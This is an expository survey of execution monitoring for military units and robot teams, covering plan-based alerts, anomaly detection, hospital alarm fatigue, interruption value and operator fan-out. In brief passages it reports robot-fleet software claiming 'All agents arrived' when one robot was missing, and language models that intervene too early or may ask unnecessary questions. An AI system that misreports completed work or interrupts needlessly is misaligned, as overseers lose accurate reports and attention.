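The two execution assistants of Wilkins and colleagues compare incoming reports with the shared plan, so people and programs must both be able to read it. The program needs definite expectations to check each report against, and the commander needs alerts in familiar terms. For example, when the platoon in the simulated battle strayed from its route, the alert gave the platoon's mission, its map position and the line where it should have been.

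### The mission model

In the main army test, the battalion's plan had 41 missions, one company's had 11 and one platoon's had six. A program can't interpret an entry such as "move" until someone specifies what a move requires, so Wilkins and colleagues specified these requirements in a separate mission model.

The model is a hierarchy in which each kind of mission inherits the methods of the kinds above it. A method is a small program that handles one aspect of a mission. The general mission, at the top, has methods that check whether a mission starts and ends on time. The movement mission, below it, adds a destination and a method that checks whether the unit has arrived. Five specific kinds of movement inherit all of this, so the developers only had to write what was different about each. This reduced the work of implementing the assistant's 37 kinds of mission.

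Other methods work out how to respond if hostile forces appear at a place the plan marks for watching, or check whether the conditions for a backup plan have been met. One kind of mission reorganises the chain of command during the operation. When such a mission takes effect, the assistant updates its record of who commands whom, and this affects which units it tracks.

### Filtering and comparing

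The assistant runs several programs at the same time. One of them, the Watchman, reads the network traffic and discards reports that do not concern its owner's plan or that barely differ from the previous report. It forwarded 13,000 of the 45,000 events in the simulated 90 minutes of fighting.

Reports go to the EA Manager, the program that holds the plan and compares events with it. For each report on a friendly unit, the program checks for a risk of friendly fire and looks up whether the unit should currently be in a particular place under the plan. If so, it compares that place with the reported location. It then deletes the report. A similar procedure handles sightings of hostile forces. The EA Manager typically has about 100 tasks open at once, such as waiting for a deadline or for a unit to confirm that it has started.

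The programs do not wait for one another, so each works with the latest information it has. An alert may therefore come a few seconds earlier or later when researchers rerun the same battle.

More recent systems can use a language model to filter events. In *LLM-Based Generalizable Hierarchical Task Planning and Execution for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (2025), a model classifies each event a robot detects as relevant or irrelevant to its task, and relevant events trigger a new plan. For robots cleaning indoors, the model can classify a barking dog as irrelevant without a specific rule about dogs. The Watchman's fixed rules are less flexible, but what they discard is probably easier to predict.

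### One move order from start to finish

In an example from Wilkins and colleagues, the plan orders a squad of ten to be at Objective Golf at 0700. The platoon leader's assistant tracks the squad.

When the order takes effect, the EA Manager calls the mission's methods for the start time, the end time and the location. These methods set up the conditions to check, such as whether the squad leaves on time, keeps to its route and reaches Golf on schedule. They may also list places where the plan expects hostile forces or requires someone to watch for them. A message then confirms that the squad has set off.

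While the squad is moving, the EA Manager compares the squad's position reports with its route and destination. If sensors detect hostile forces at one of the listed places, the assistant might alert the platoon leader, call off the move, start a backup plan or offer the leader a choice of these, depending on the mission.

Meanwhile, a timer runs towards 0700. A plan can require a mission to end at exactly a given time, no later or no earlier, so the assistant has to detect both late and early events. It also needs a tolerance, because squads rarely finish at the exact second. With the default of 30 seconds, a squad due at exactly 0700 is on time between 06:59:30 and 07:00:30. A tightly coordinated operation might allow only ten seconds either way. Once the squad confirms that it has finished, the assistant checks its final position and moves on to the next mission in the plan.

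### Where is the squad?

Checking that the squad has reached Golf is harder than it sounds because its ten soldiers are in ten different places. The obvious method, averaging their positions, can give a location where there are no soldiers. On a road that follows a long curve, the squad may form a large semicircle, and the average position is then somewhere inside the curve.

One straggler can also distort the average. Suppose nine soldiers are at Golf and the tenth is stuck two kilometres back with a working transmitter. The squad's average position is then 200 metres from Golf, which exceeds the assistant's default tolerance of 150 metres, so the assistant would report the whole squad as out of position.

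Whether that alert is useful depends on the mission. One soldier at Golf is enough to observe a valley, but the commander might want all ten there for an attack. Wilkins and colleagues therefore let each kind of mission use its own method for locating a unit. For instance, when two units have to coordinate at a point, the method checks whether any part of each unit is there. Their movement missions still use the average, despite the weaknesses they describe, although someone could write a better method and add it to the mission model.

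A related problem appeared in a simulated fleet of 20 robots. In *Correctness Boundaries of Typed Plans for Natural-Language Robot Fleet Control*, Tuzov, Vizitei and colleagues (2026) describe a run in which the software reported "All agents arrived" while one robot the operator had asked for was still at its starting position. A revised plan had left that robot out, so the arrival check covered only the others. The researchers suggest that such systems should report separately which robots the operator requested, which the plan included or skipped, and which arrived.

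### Alerts for a person and for a robot

The robot assistant of Wilkins and colleagues has the same basic design but different inputs. Each robot sends its location, speed and orientation twice a second, so in a team of three, each robot's assistant receives at least six messages a second, including those from its own robot. The assistant compares these messages with the robot's current waypoint. A robot that is not getting closer to its waypoint may be off course or turning, so the assistant gives it time to finish a turn before raising an alert.

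The human controller and the robot's control software need some alerts at different times. Suppose a robot on patrol spots an intruder and, under a standing policy, starts a pursuit. It follows the intruder and searches whenever the intruder slips out of view. When the robot loses sight of the intruder, its control software needs an alert immediately so that it can change the robot's direction or adjust its sensors. An immediate alert would be of little use to the human controller, because the robot may find the intruder again within seconds.

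The assistant therefore waits for an adjustable interval before alerting the person. The robot's plan-management software also waits, then drops the pursuit and sends the robot back on patrol if the search is making no progress. Some controllers may still want to know every time the target disappears, for example to plot its movements.

### Speed and limits

The army assistant raised its alerts in less than two seconds, well within the required five. Wilkins and colleagues had designed it for a dozen inputs a second, but when they ran the battle at ten times its real speed, the EA Manager kept up with an average of 24 inputs a second. They first had to change the underlying control software, which originally slowed down badly at more than 12 new facts a second. Handling the facts in batches cut the response time for 2,000 of them by 72%.

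The robots had less computing power to spare, with only 20% of the onboard processor available for both control and monitoring. Their assistant still detected events within a second. It saved time partly by using only a robot's latest report when several had piled up.

The assistant was therefore limited less by speed than by its models. It could monitor only what somebody had modelled, and modelling had already taken most of the effort. It could detect two friendly units that came too close outside their planned boundaries, but not a unit that was inside its boundary and facing the wrong way. It used only coarse terrain data, because detailed analysis would have overloaded the computers. Predicting failures was left to future work, so the assistant could report at 0701 that the squad was late but could not calculate at 0640 that it would be.

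A plan can also misrepresent what the overseer wanted. Language models can translate an ordinary command into a plan that a program can read, which makes such plans much easier to produce. Tuzov and colleagues tested this on 44 cases. When five models ran on local hardware without an enforced output format, 70% to 87% of the plans passed checks of their structure and of some of the command's requirements.

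A plan that passes its checks may still be wrong. In one simulation, the operator asked for a column, but the plan's coordinates put the robots side by side. The robots formed up exactly as planned, so a monitor that compared them only with the plan would have found nothing wrong. *Verification-Gated Agentic Mission-State Governance for Intelligent Industrial Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) describes a partial safeguard, in which a language model's output is a proposal that must pass fixed checks on matters such as the robots' abilities, their remaining energy and the order of tasks. These checks can stop a plan the robots can't carry out, but they would not catch this mistake, because the robots can form a side-by-side line as well as a column. To catch it, someone or something has to compare the plan with the original command.

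### Monitoring without a plan

The main alternative is anomaly detection, in which a program learns normal behaviour and flags departures from it. Wilkins and colleagues discuss an early version by Doyle (1995), which measured how far a sensor's readings were from typical ones. They point out that the user still had to work out whether an unusual reading threatened the plan.

Anomaly detection has become more important because many robots now learn skills by imitating demonstrations. Such a robot has no detailed written plan for a task like folding a towel, but there are recordings of successful runs. The method in *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025) compares the robot's current camera image with images from normal runs and raises an alarm if even the closest match is too different.

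Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, turn what the robot sees, and in some versions what it is about to do, into a score for how unfamiliar the situation is. They use successful runs to set an alarm threshold for each stage of the task, with a statistical limit on the rate of false alarms. The advantage over a handwritten model is that nobody has to foresee the failures. Even in a task as simple as putting a square on a peg, the robot sometimes dropped the square early, dropped it late, left it tilted or never picked it up.

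But an unfamiliar situation does not always lead to failure. The researchers gave the robot a crumpled towel with a spatula beside it, a setup it had never seen in training. The robot usually failed to fold the towel but could still succeed. The limit on false alarms depends on new successful runs resembling the old ones, so it offers little protection when conditions change.

Requiring two kinds of evidence can reduce such false alarms. The program in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) raises an alarm only when the scene is unfamiliar and the robot's choice of action is also unusually uncertain. It still predicted 91% of failures and raised fewer false alarms than a version that needed only one of the two signs. The more sensitive version may be better where a missed failure could injure someone.

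Familiar behaviour can also be wrong. *ConditionNET* (Sliwowski and Lee, 2025) gives the example of a robot that is told to pick up the apple juice but takes the orange juice. Its gripper closes around a bottle and registers a force, just as it would if the robot had picked up the right one. To detect the mistake, a monitor has to know which bottle the robot was supposed to take.

Anomaly detection can work for a whole team when normal behaviour follows a regular pattern. In *Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems*, Wenger, Eberhard and Ebel (2025) studied robots that spread out to watch over an area. These robots keep their distance from one another, so a hostile robot can drive the others away from a spot by occupying it. Their program learned from simulated normal movements how likely each move was, given the positions of the other robots and the edges of the area. It caught at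 least 80% of each of five types of hostile robot, including some that approached their target in small, inconspicuous steps. It wrongly flagged fewer than 5% of normal robots, which could still mean about one false alarm in a team of 20.

Missions with more complicated rules are harder to learn from examples. In *High-Level Multi-Robot Trajectory Planning And Spurious Behavior Detection*, Salanova, Roche and colleagues (2025) trained a network on simulated runs that followed or broke a rule. Guessing whether a run followed the rule would have been right about half the time.

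| Rule for the team | How the team broke it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out of certain zones | Entered one | 99.6% |
| Visit places in a set order | Used a different order | 88.3% |
| Be in several places at the same time | Visited them one after another | 82.6% |
| Repeat a route several times | Changed one repetition | 80.7% |
| Use only one of two paths | Did not fully avoid the other | 78.3% |
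| Meet a condition before entering an area | Entered too early | 66.8% |

The network did worst on the rule that depends on what the team has already done, which is a strong argument for using the plan when there is one. Salanova and colleagues had written every rule as a logical formula to generate the training runs, and a program could have checked the same records against the formula directly. They also had to retrain the network for each rule. It could classify a run only after the run had ended, and it did not identify the robot at fault. They suggest that giving the network the formula might avoid the retraining.

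### Learning what the plan should expect

Much of the recent work on robots combines the two approaches. The robot's task determines what should happen, and a learned model estimates from camera images whether it has happened. This could reduce the work of writing models by hand.

In Sliwowski and Lee's system, a plan specifies the robot's current action and whether the scene should show the conditions for starting it or the result of completing it. A network trained on labelled recordings judges which of these the camera image shows, if either, and a mismatch that lasts for eight frames counts as an anomaly. The system detected anomalies with 96% accuracy. Without the part of the network that receives the planned action, accuracy fell to 62%. (That version also lacked a training technique, but removing the technique alone cost only four percentage points.)

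The network takes about 21 milliseconds per check, so it can keep up with a moving robot. However, the system suspends its checks during the main part of an action, when the images are ambiguous. In one trial, a person pulled the robot while it was pouring a drink, and the drink spilled, but the system reported the problem only when the pouring should have been finished. The system also worked poorly on types of robot it had not seen in training.

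*From Robot Execution Traces to Monitoring Graphs* (Mitrevski, Ramirez-Amaro and Dean, 2026) presents a method for producing something closer to a plan that both people and machines can read. A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, describes each step of several successful runs. A language model summarises the descriptions and turns them into a graph of stages, such as approaching a cup and holding it, with arrows for the permitted moves between them. During a new run, another vision-language model identifies the current stage, and any move not shown by an arrow triggers an alarm.

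In one run, the robot dropped a cup, and after a short delay the monitor correctly detected that the robot was no longer holding it. But false alarms were frequent. Some occurred because the gripper hid part of the cup, and others because the graph had no arrow from being in front of the cup to approaching it. A person could read the graph and add the missing arrow, which would be much harder to do with a rule inside a neural network. Editing the graph cannot fix every mistake. In another run, the model wrongly reported that the robot had put its cup down, probably because it picked out a different cup on the counter. Mitrevski and colleagues illustrated the monitoring with individual runs and did not test whether it was fast enough for real-time use.

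A short description of the task can sometimes serve as the plan. Sentinel, a monitor described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), checks whether a robot's intended movements stay consistent from one moment to the next. It also uses a vision-language model, given the task description, to assess whether the robot is making progress, which can catch a robot that moves smoothly but achieves nothing. *RoboMonitor* (2026) reduces the need for human labelling by learning first from unlabelled recordings. It then needs only a smaller labelled set to recognise the stage of a task, its completion and failures.

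Prediction, which the army assistant lacked, has also advanced. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) trains one program to recognise failure from camera images and another to forecast the result of the robot's next action, so the monitor can warn of a risky action before the robot carries it out. In simulated and real-world tests with several robot control programs, the monitor balanced accuracy and early warning well.

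Most of these newer monitors track one robot during one short task. A battalion's assistant would also need to identify which other units depend on that task, and the shared plan is still the natural place to find that information.

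## When should the assistant interrupt the person in charge?

An assistant that checks every report against the plan can find far more deviations than anyone has time to read about. Hospitals have known this problem for decades from monitors that sound an alarm for every deviation. In Tsien and Fackler's *Poor Prognosis for Existing Monitors in the Intensive Care Unit* (1997), a trained observer recorded every alarm at one bed at a time in a children's intensive care unit, and the bedside nurse checked the record. The observer recorded 2,942 alarms in 298 hours, about ten an hour. Of these, 86% were false, 6% were true but clinically irrelevant, and 8% mattered. Staff therefore heard an important alarm roughly every 75 minutes, along with about a dozen others.

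Certain devices and situations produced a disproportionate share of the false alarms. When nobody was treating the patient, 74% of the alarms for average blood pressure, measured by a catheter in an artery, were true. The figure was below 1% for heart rate measured by a pulse oximeter, a sensor that shines light through the skin. Only 2% of the alarms set off by staff handling the patient were important.

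More recent figures are not much better. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, 2026) reports that 72% to 99% of intensive-care alarms in earlier studies required no action, and up to 94% in newer reviews. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* (Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues, 2025) notes that much of the research only sorts alarms into true and false, although a true alarm may still call for no treatment. In the studies it cites, fewer than 23% of all alarms required staff to intervene. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (Masabo, Waswa and colleagues, 2026) reports 565,413 alarms from 49 infants in a Kenyan newborn unit, about 35 an hour for each infant. Of these alarms, 87% ended within 30 seconds.

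People pay less attention to alarms when many of them are false. In *Barriers to managing clinical alarms in intensive care units*, a survey in São Paulo, 28 of 33 nurses and 41 of 59 nursing technicians said that frequent false alarms reduce attention or response.

An obvious remedy is to wait before sounding the alarm, in case the problem passes. Masabo and colleagues recommend longer delays and cite a study in which a 15-second delay cut alarms by 70%, although their own monitors already included a 15-second delay by default. Even a long delay doesn't prevent alarms caused by faulty equipment. *From perception to response*, a 2026 review of wearable monitors, describes a system that raised an alert only after a reading had been abnormal for 14 minutes. Of the system's 972 alerts, 878 were about technical problems. Reviewers could confirm only 33 of the other 94 as true.

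Fewer alarms may not make patients safer. The studies that Ferreira and colleagues reviewed rarely measured what happened to patients, and Klopfenstein and colleagues note that nobody yet knows whether removing unhelpful alarms makes staff respond better to the rest.

### Eight kinds of alert

Wilkins and colleagues sort the alerts that a plan-based monitor might give into eight categories. They generalised these categories from alerts that had been useful for soldiers and robots.

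| Category | Example | What the monitor has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Plan constraint violated | A squad is late, or a member withdraws from a task it had agreed to do | Compare reports with the plan |
| Policy constraint violated | A robot's battery runs low, or two friendly units endanger each other | Check rules that apply under every plan |
| New opportunity | A target that nobody expected comes within reach | Recognise signs that a better plan may exist |
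| Adversarial activity | Hostile vehicles approach a platoon | Interpret uncertain data about an opponent |
| Projected problem, opportunity or adversarial activity | A robot is so far behind that it will miss its deadline | Extrapolate or simulate |
| Contingency plan suggested | Hostile forces reach the place where a backup plan applies | Watch for conditions listed in the plan |
| System problem | Sensor data stop arriving | Notice that something is missing |
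| Reporting requirement | A robot on patrol sees a fire and has orders to report any fire | Match events to a list |

The categories need different techniques because they differ in the data, computing and response they require. The monitor can detect a late squad by comparing two times. Predicting that the squad will be late may require a simulation, which could slow down the monitor's other work. Proving that a better plan exists is about as hard as writing one, so for opportunities the monitor checks for standard signs and leaves the judgement to the overseer. Reporting requirements cover events whose importance the program cannot assess at all. The robot can report a fire without working out how the fire affects its mission, because the overseer may know something that makes the fire important.

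The categories are partly a matter of convenience. Hostile activity often violates the plan too, but Wilkins and colleagues gave it a separate category because it needs its own algorithms. They did not try out the whole scheme in one system. The army assistant had 13 types of alert, but none for opportunities, projections or system problems. The robot version added alerts for a robot that had stopped communicating and for a collision expected within seconds.

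### When is news worth an interruption?

Wilkins and colleagues define the value of information as its practical importance to the recipient, mainly for making decisions. (Information theory uses the term for how much a message reduces uncertainty, regardless of what it means to the recipient.) News that a bridge has collapsed is very valuable to a commander about to send a convoy across it, but has no value to one who already knows. Good news can also be valuable. A report that everything is on schedule supports the decision to carry on, especially when much is uncertain.

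The value of an alert is the benefit of drawing someone's attention to a piece of information minus the harm of interrupting them, so it can be low even when the information is valuable. For example, if a supply unit finds a road that will save an hour tomorrow while the commander is directing a platoon under fire, the commander will want to hear about the road later.

A reminder can also be valuable when it contains almost no new information. Suppose the commander learns at breakfast that the bridge is down, then at noon starts to order the convoy across it. The commander has already been told about the collapse, but a reminder could save the convoy. A message's value as information and the value of delivering it would be the same for a person with unlimited attention who never forgot anything.

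### Ranks or computed utilities?

One way to weigh these benefits and costs is to put numbers on them. Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (2013), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, a paper they first presented in 1999, do this for email. Their model estimates what the user is doing from the calendar, the sound in the room, and keyboard and mouse activity. It also estimates how much the user loses for each minute that a message goes unread, and when the user would look at it without being prompted. The net value of an alert is then

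(loss per minute × minutes until the user would look anyway) − expected cost of interrupting now.

As an invented example, suppose the user loses two points for every minute a message waits and will probably check email in ten minutes. Alerting the user now saves 20 points. The model estimates a 70% chance that the user is concentrating on writing, when an interruption would lose 25 points, and a 30% chance that the user is browsing, when it would lose 5. The expected loss from interrupting is 0.7 × 25 + 0.3 × 5 = 19 points, so the alert is just worth giving. If the user were going to check in eight minutes, an alert would save only 16 points, so the assistant should wait.

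The same calculation can justify grouping messages. If an alert would save 12 points but the interruption would lose 19, the alert is not worth sending alone. Two such alerts combined would save 24 points and might lose only 21. Horvitz and colleagues warn that adding up the savings can overstate the benefit, because messages that arrive together may be about the same thing.

Wilkins and colleagues decided against such calculations for the army. Nobody could list all the commander's options or put reliable numbers on the outcomes, particularly when lives were at stake, and experts might disagree. Precise results from a poor model could also give a false sense of security. The researchers used measurements such as distance and delay only to sort possible alerts into a few ranks.

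Ranks also suit the decision about how to present an alert, because there are only a few options. Similarly, a driver who has decided whether to stop for fuel before the end of the trip can ignore the exact reading on the gauge. The army already had four priority levels that soldiers knew by name, from "flash", generally for threats to life, down to "routine". In a fast-moving battle, the assistant could show only alerts at the highest level.

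Using ranks rather than calculated values seems right for a battalion, but it has disadvantages. Ranks cannot be added together, so they cannot be used to decide whether three routine alerts justify an interruption when one would not. They also depend on thresholds, so a unit 151 metres out of place can trigger an alert when one 149 metres out does not. Finally, a calculated value can be checked by measuring the harm that the delay or interruption caused, whereas a rank can only be compared with another expert's opinion.

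The army design is weakest at judging how much an interruption would disrupt the commander. The value of an alert depends, by definition, on what the commander is doing, but the assistant could not tell what that was. It modeled the commander's state of mind using only a record of recent events and alerts, along with general features of the situation such as the pace of operations. In practice, it mostly estimated what the commander already knew and hardly estimated how busy the commander was. Wilkins and colleagues say that a fuller model would be ideal, and their framework can accept numerical estimates if someone supplies them.

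### The rules for holding back alerts

By default, the army assistant considers an alert only when a unit is at least 30 seconds late or 150 metres out of place. After an alert, it holds back others of the same type about the same unit for 120 seconds, or 90 seconds if they concern hostile forces. If the deviation keeps growing, it repeats the alert at set steps, generally with a lower priority. It also merges related alerts about several units into one about the larger unit they belong to.

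An alert expires after 12 minutes. The assistant then stops treating it as a reason to hold back a new alert, because the commander may have forgotten the old one. Users can change all these settings, and the plan can change some of them for particular missions.

Two kinds of alert, for hostile vehicles nearby and for friendly fire, were so frequent that they needed their own rules. Many hostile vehicles may be moving near a platoon at once, so the assistant groups those close enough to be a threat and gives an alert only when the group becomes significantly stronger or its nearest member gets significantly closer. Friendly units are often within range of each other's weapons, so the assistant gives no friendly-fire alert while both units are inside the boundaries the plan assigns them.

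The table follows one platoon through the rules. It should leave at exactly 0900 and keep to a marked route. The commander uses the defaults and has also asked for a repeat if the platoon becomes ten minutes late or 300 metres out of place. (These last two settings are invented.)

| Time | Reports | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00:20 | The platoon has not left | None, because 20 seconds is within the tolerance |
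| 09:00:30 | It still has not left | Schedule alert |
| 09:04 | It sets off | None, because the delay never reached ten minutes |
| 09:10 | It is 140 metres off its route | None |
| 09:11 | It is 160 metres off, and so are two of its squads | One position alert about the whole platoon |
| 09:12 | It is 310 metres off | None, because the last position alert was only a minute ago |
| 09:13 | It is 320 metres off | Second position alert, with lower priority |
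| 09:25 | It has stopped, still 320 metres off | New position alert, because the last one has expired |

The commander receives four alerts in 25 minutes. Without the rules, every position report from 09:11 onwards could have triggered another alert. If the platoon had strayed into a neighbour's area and come within weapons range, the friendly-fire alert would have gone out at once, because the two-minute rule applies only to alerts of the same type.

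The example also shows the risk of the assistant assuming that the commander has taken in every recent alert. A commander who missed the one at 09:13 would hear nothing more about the platoon's position for 12 minutes, unless the platoon drifted further. The wearable monitor in *From perception to response* avoided this by sending reminders until a nurse acknowledged the alert. Acknowledging alerts takes time, but it gives the program some evidence that a person has seen them.

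### How good were the alerts?

Wilkins and colleagues tested the rules in a simulated operation lasting 13.5 hours. The battalion's assistant gave 78 alerts, 73 of them during the battle in the last 90 minutes, which had more than 45,000 events. That is about one alert every 74 seconds. The script for the first 12 hours had only a few dozen reports, so the small number of alerts in that period is not evidence of restraint.

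| Subject of the battalion's alerts | Number |
|---|---|
| Hostile forces near a friendly unit | 33 |
| Hostile activity on an expected approach route | 17 |
| Risk of friendly fire | 9 |
| Conditions for a backup plan met | 5 |
| Activity at a place the plan marks for watching | 5 |
| Friendly unit off schedule | 3 |
| Friendly unit out of position | 2 |

The published counts add up to 74, which leaves four alerts unexplained. Only five alerts were about a friendly unit being off schedule or out of position, so the test is much more informative about warnings of an enemy than about warnings that a team is losing its coordination.

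The developers and their military experts judged that fewer than 10% of the alerts should not have been given. None of the 26 flash alerts was among them. They also concluded that the assistant had missed no important situation. Wilkins and colleagues contrast this with the children's intensive care unit, where 86% of alarms were false, but an alert can be true and still unwanted, so the better comparison is with the 92% of hospital alarms that were false or irrelevant. The difference is still very large, although the army's data came from a simulator and the hospital's came from sensors attached to real children.

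A bigger problem is that the judges may not have been independent. The paper thanks two outside experts as its "primary collaborators and evaluators", and feedback from experts had already shaped the rules about which alerts were worth giving. People who help decide what deserves an alert will probably approve of most of the resulting alerts. The judges were also not commanding anyone while they assessed the alerts, and an alert that looks reasonable on a list might be very unwelcome to someone dealing with three other emergencies.

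Wilkins and colleagues acknowledge that such judgements are subjective and that they had no firm data on how many unwanted alerts would make a user switch the assistant off. They deliberately leaned towards giving too many alerts to avoid missing an important one.

The evaluation also had no other system for comparison. Running the same battle without the rules for holding back alerts would have shown how much each rule contributed. Most importantly, although the evaluation makes it plausible that a commander could tolerate the alerts, nobody measured whether commanders made better decisions with the assistant. Seo and colleagues later ran a trial of this kind for pairs of teammates in simulated rescues, with and without a program that interrupted them, but the army assistant never had one.

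### Agents that decide when to ask

Much recent research on interruptions is about language-model agents that can stop and ask a person a question. A question takes up the person's attention, as an alert does, but the agent has to decide whether to ask before it knows the answer.

Suppose an agent is choosing a route for the convoy. Taking the bridge is worth 10 points if it is intact and −20 if it is down, while a slower route through a ford is worth 4 either way. The agent thinks the bridge is 90% likely to be intact, so taking it has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. If the agent could first ask a scout, it would take the bridge if it was intact and the ford otherwise, for an expected value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4. Asking raises the expected value by 2.4 points, so the agent should ask only if the penalty for asking is smaller than that.

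The value of interrupting is different when the monitor already has the answer. If the bridge is down, telling the commander is worth 24 points, because it raises the score from −20 to 4. If the bridge is intact, telling the commander is worth nothing, because the commander would have used the bridge anyway.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, built this calculation into an agent. A language model estimates what the user might want, considers possible answers to several questions, and works out how much each question would improve its decision. It asks the most useful one and repeats the process until no question would help enough to justify asking it. The tests included identifying one of 100 animals, diagnosing one of 15 diseases from real conversations with doctors, choosing flights and shopping online. Diagnosing a disease correctly earned ten times as much as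 identifying an animal correctly, so the agent had more reason to ask questions about diseases. The untuned method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

However, the researchers had fixed the points for success and the penalty for each question, and they limited the answers to yes or no or a set of choices. A battalion lacks such numbers and clear alternatives.

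*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with simulated customers and found that an adapted version of the method did not help in longer customer-service tasks. Each question counted as one unit of demand on the user's attention, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to one more if it was not worth asking. On a scale of 0 to 100, the demand was 30.7 with the adapted version and 29.5 with agents that could ask as often as they liked. Agents using the adapted version also did slightly worse at the task. They may have been poor at estimating what an answer would be worth when the possibilities were so open.

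A fixed limit on questions worked better. Allowing one, two or three questions reduced the demand on the person's attention by 73%, 52% and 36%, respectively, and the agents kept 86% to 94% of their reward. But they had earned much of that reward without asking anything, and they kept 49%, 71% and 80% of the extra reward that questions had brought.

The number of questions was a poor measure of how tiring a conversation was. Zhang and colleagues had two annotators compare pairs of conversations. When one conversation contained more questions, they found it more tiring only 62.5% of the time. When both had the same number, they picked the one with the higher attention cost as more tiring 75% of the time, mainly because its questions were less worth asking. The length of the questions hardly mattered. This is only two people's opinion of conversations they did not take part in, but it fits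 the hospital researchers' view that the relevance of alarms matters as well as their number.

The agents were more selective when a second check compared each question with a record of the user's earlier answers. This check reduced the demand on the user's attention by a further 13%, removing 20% of the least valuable questions and only 5% of the most valuable. Without the record, the check removed good and bad questions alike. The army assistant's history of alerts has a similar purpose, though it records what the program has sent the commander rather than what the commander has said.

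Judging an agent only by the questions it asks can also hide its failures. In the shopping tests, even agents with no limit on questions learned just 31% of what the customers wanted but had not mentioned. Similarly, an evaluation that counts only unwanted alerts misses the alerts that should have been sent but weren't, so someone has to look for those too.

An organisation can set a limit on alerts before it builds the monitor. *From Sentiment to Signal*, a 2026 proposal for intensive care, gives the example of a program that checks 20 patients six times a day. If it raises an alert on 5% of the 120 checks, staff receive six a day, and if only a fifth of those are useful, about five are a waste of time. Suppose instead that the unit requires at least one in three alerts to be useful and will accept at most two a day. The program can then raise alerts on no more than 1.7% of checks. Setting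 such a limit forces designers and users to agree on what is tolerable. For an overseer whose team may be in danger, the limit should probably apply only to less urgent alerts, since the third threat to life in a day matters as much as the first.

The timing of interruptions matters as well as their number. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which the timing of an interruption affected how well people did their task, and argues that the value of asking an agent's user a question should also change as the work goes on. Language models tend to step in early. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026), people and language models watched a student work on brain teasers and could offer help. The models intervened 94% of the time, typically about a quarter of the way through. People intervened 74% of the time, about three-quarters of the way through, and gave away less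 of the solution. Waiting is good teaching because the student may find the mistake alone, but a commander whose platoon is heading for an ambush would prefer an early warning.

Data from everyday use show that agents adjust how often they ask. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 500,000 sessions with the company's programming agent, Claude Code. The agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of cases). In another 23%, it stopped to request access or approval, which an agent often cannot get any other way. Anthropic used Claude itself to classify the reasons, and cautions that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments.

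## How many team members can one person oversee?

Even well-chosen alerts take time to deal with, so one person can look after only so many members. For machines, researchers call this number the fan-out and estimate it from two times. A robot's neglect time is how long it performs acceptably with nobody attending to it. Its interaction time is how long a person needs to set it right again. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, give the upper limit as

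fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1.

Suppose a robot works for 60 seconds before it needs help (the neglect time), and helping it takes 15 seconds (the interaction time). While that robot works unattended, the person has time to help four others, so the fan-out is five. Doubling the neglect time or halving the interaction time would raise the fan-out to nine.

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, reach the same formula by asking what share of a person's time each robot takes. A robot that needs 15 seconds out of every 75 takes a fifth, so five robots leave the person no free time. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. With that limit, the same person could manage only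 three robots (0.7 × 5 = 3.5, rounded down).

A longer neglect time is not always better. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a slower robot takes longer to reach an obstacle, so a person can leave it alone for longer, but it gets less done. A robot that took its instructions in formal logic might work alone for hours, but writing those instructions could take more time than the robot saved. Olsen and Goodrich also expect each interaction to become harder as the number of robots grows, because the person has to remember what every robot was doing.

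Interaction time is hard to measure because an observer can't tell whether someone staring at a screen is thinking about a robot or daydreaming. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood instead measure how many robots a person can operate and how long each stays active, and calculate the interaction effort from those.

For a team of different robots, Crandall and colleagues replace the formula with a test of whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the person to help all the others. Suppose three robots have neglect times of 60, 30 and 20 seconds and interaction times of 15, 10 and 10 seconds. The first two pass, but the third fails because helping the other two takes 25 seconds and the third robot's performance drops below the acceptable level after 20.

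### Waiting for attention

The basic formula assumes that the person turns to each robot the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell add the time it spends waiting:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

If each robot in the first example waits 15 seconds for attention, the fan-out drops from five to three. A machine may wait because the person is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that anything is wrong.

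Cummings and Mitchell tested how much each kind of waiting matters by having 12 people supervise four simulated drones attacking targets on a schedule. Each person had one of four aids, so only three people used each. The simplest aid was a table of times, and the next was a coloured timeline. The third also marked upcoming busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule. The most automated aid armed and fired the weapons unless the person vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

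Waiting caused by unnoticed problems averaged 264 seconds, and waiting caused by queueing averaged 35 seconds. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting in the quieter sessions and 72% in the busier ones. Including waiting time cut the predicted fan-out (the number of team members one person can oversee) by 36% with the most automated aid and by as much as 67% with the others.

The aid that suggested changes did surprisingly badly in the busier sessions. People focused so much on smoothing out the predicted busy periods that they neglected drones that already needed help. The aid's suggestions could also solve one scheduling conflict and create another.

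Twelve people are too few to compare four aids with much confidence, and the researchers measured unnoticed problems indirectly. They counted a problem as unnoticed when a drone needed help and the operator was not doing anything, which would include some time spent thinking. Waiting time also depends on the number of machines, so a time measured with four drones may be too long for two and too short for eight. The formula is therefore better for comparing designs than for setting an exact limit.

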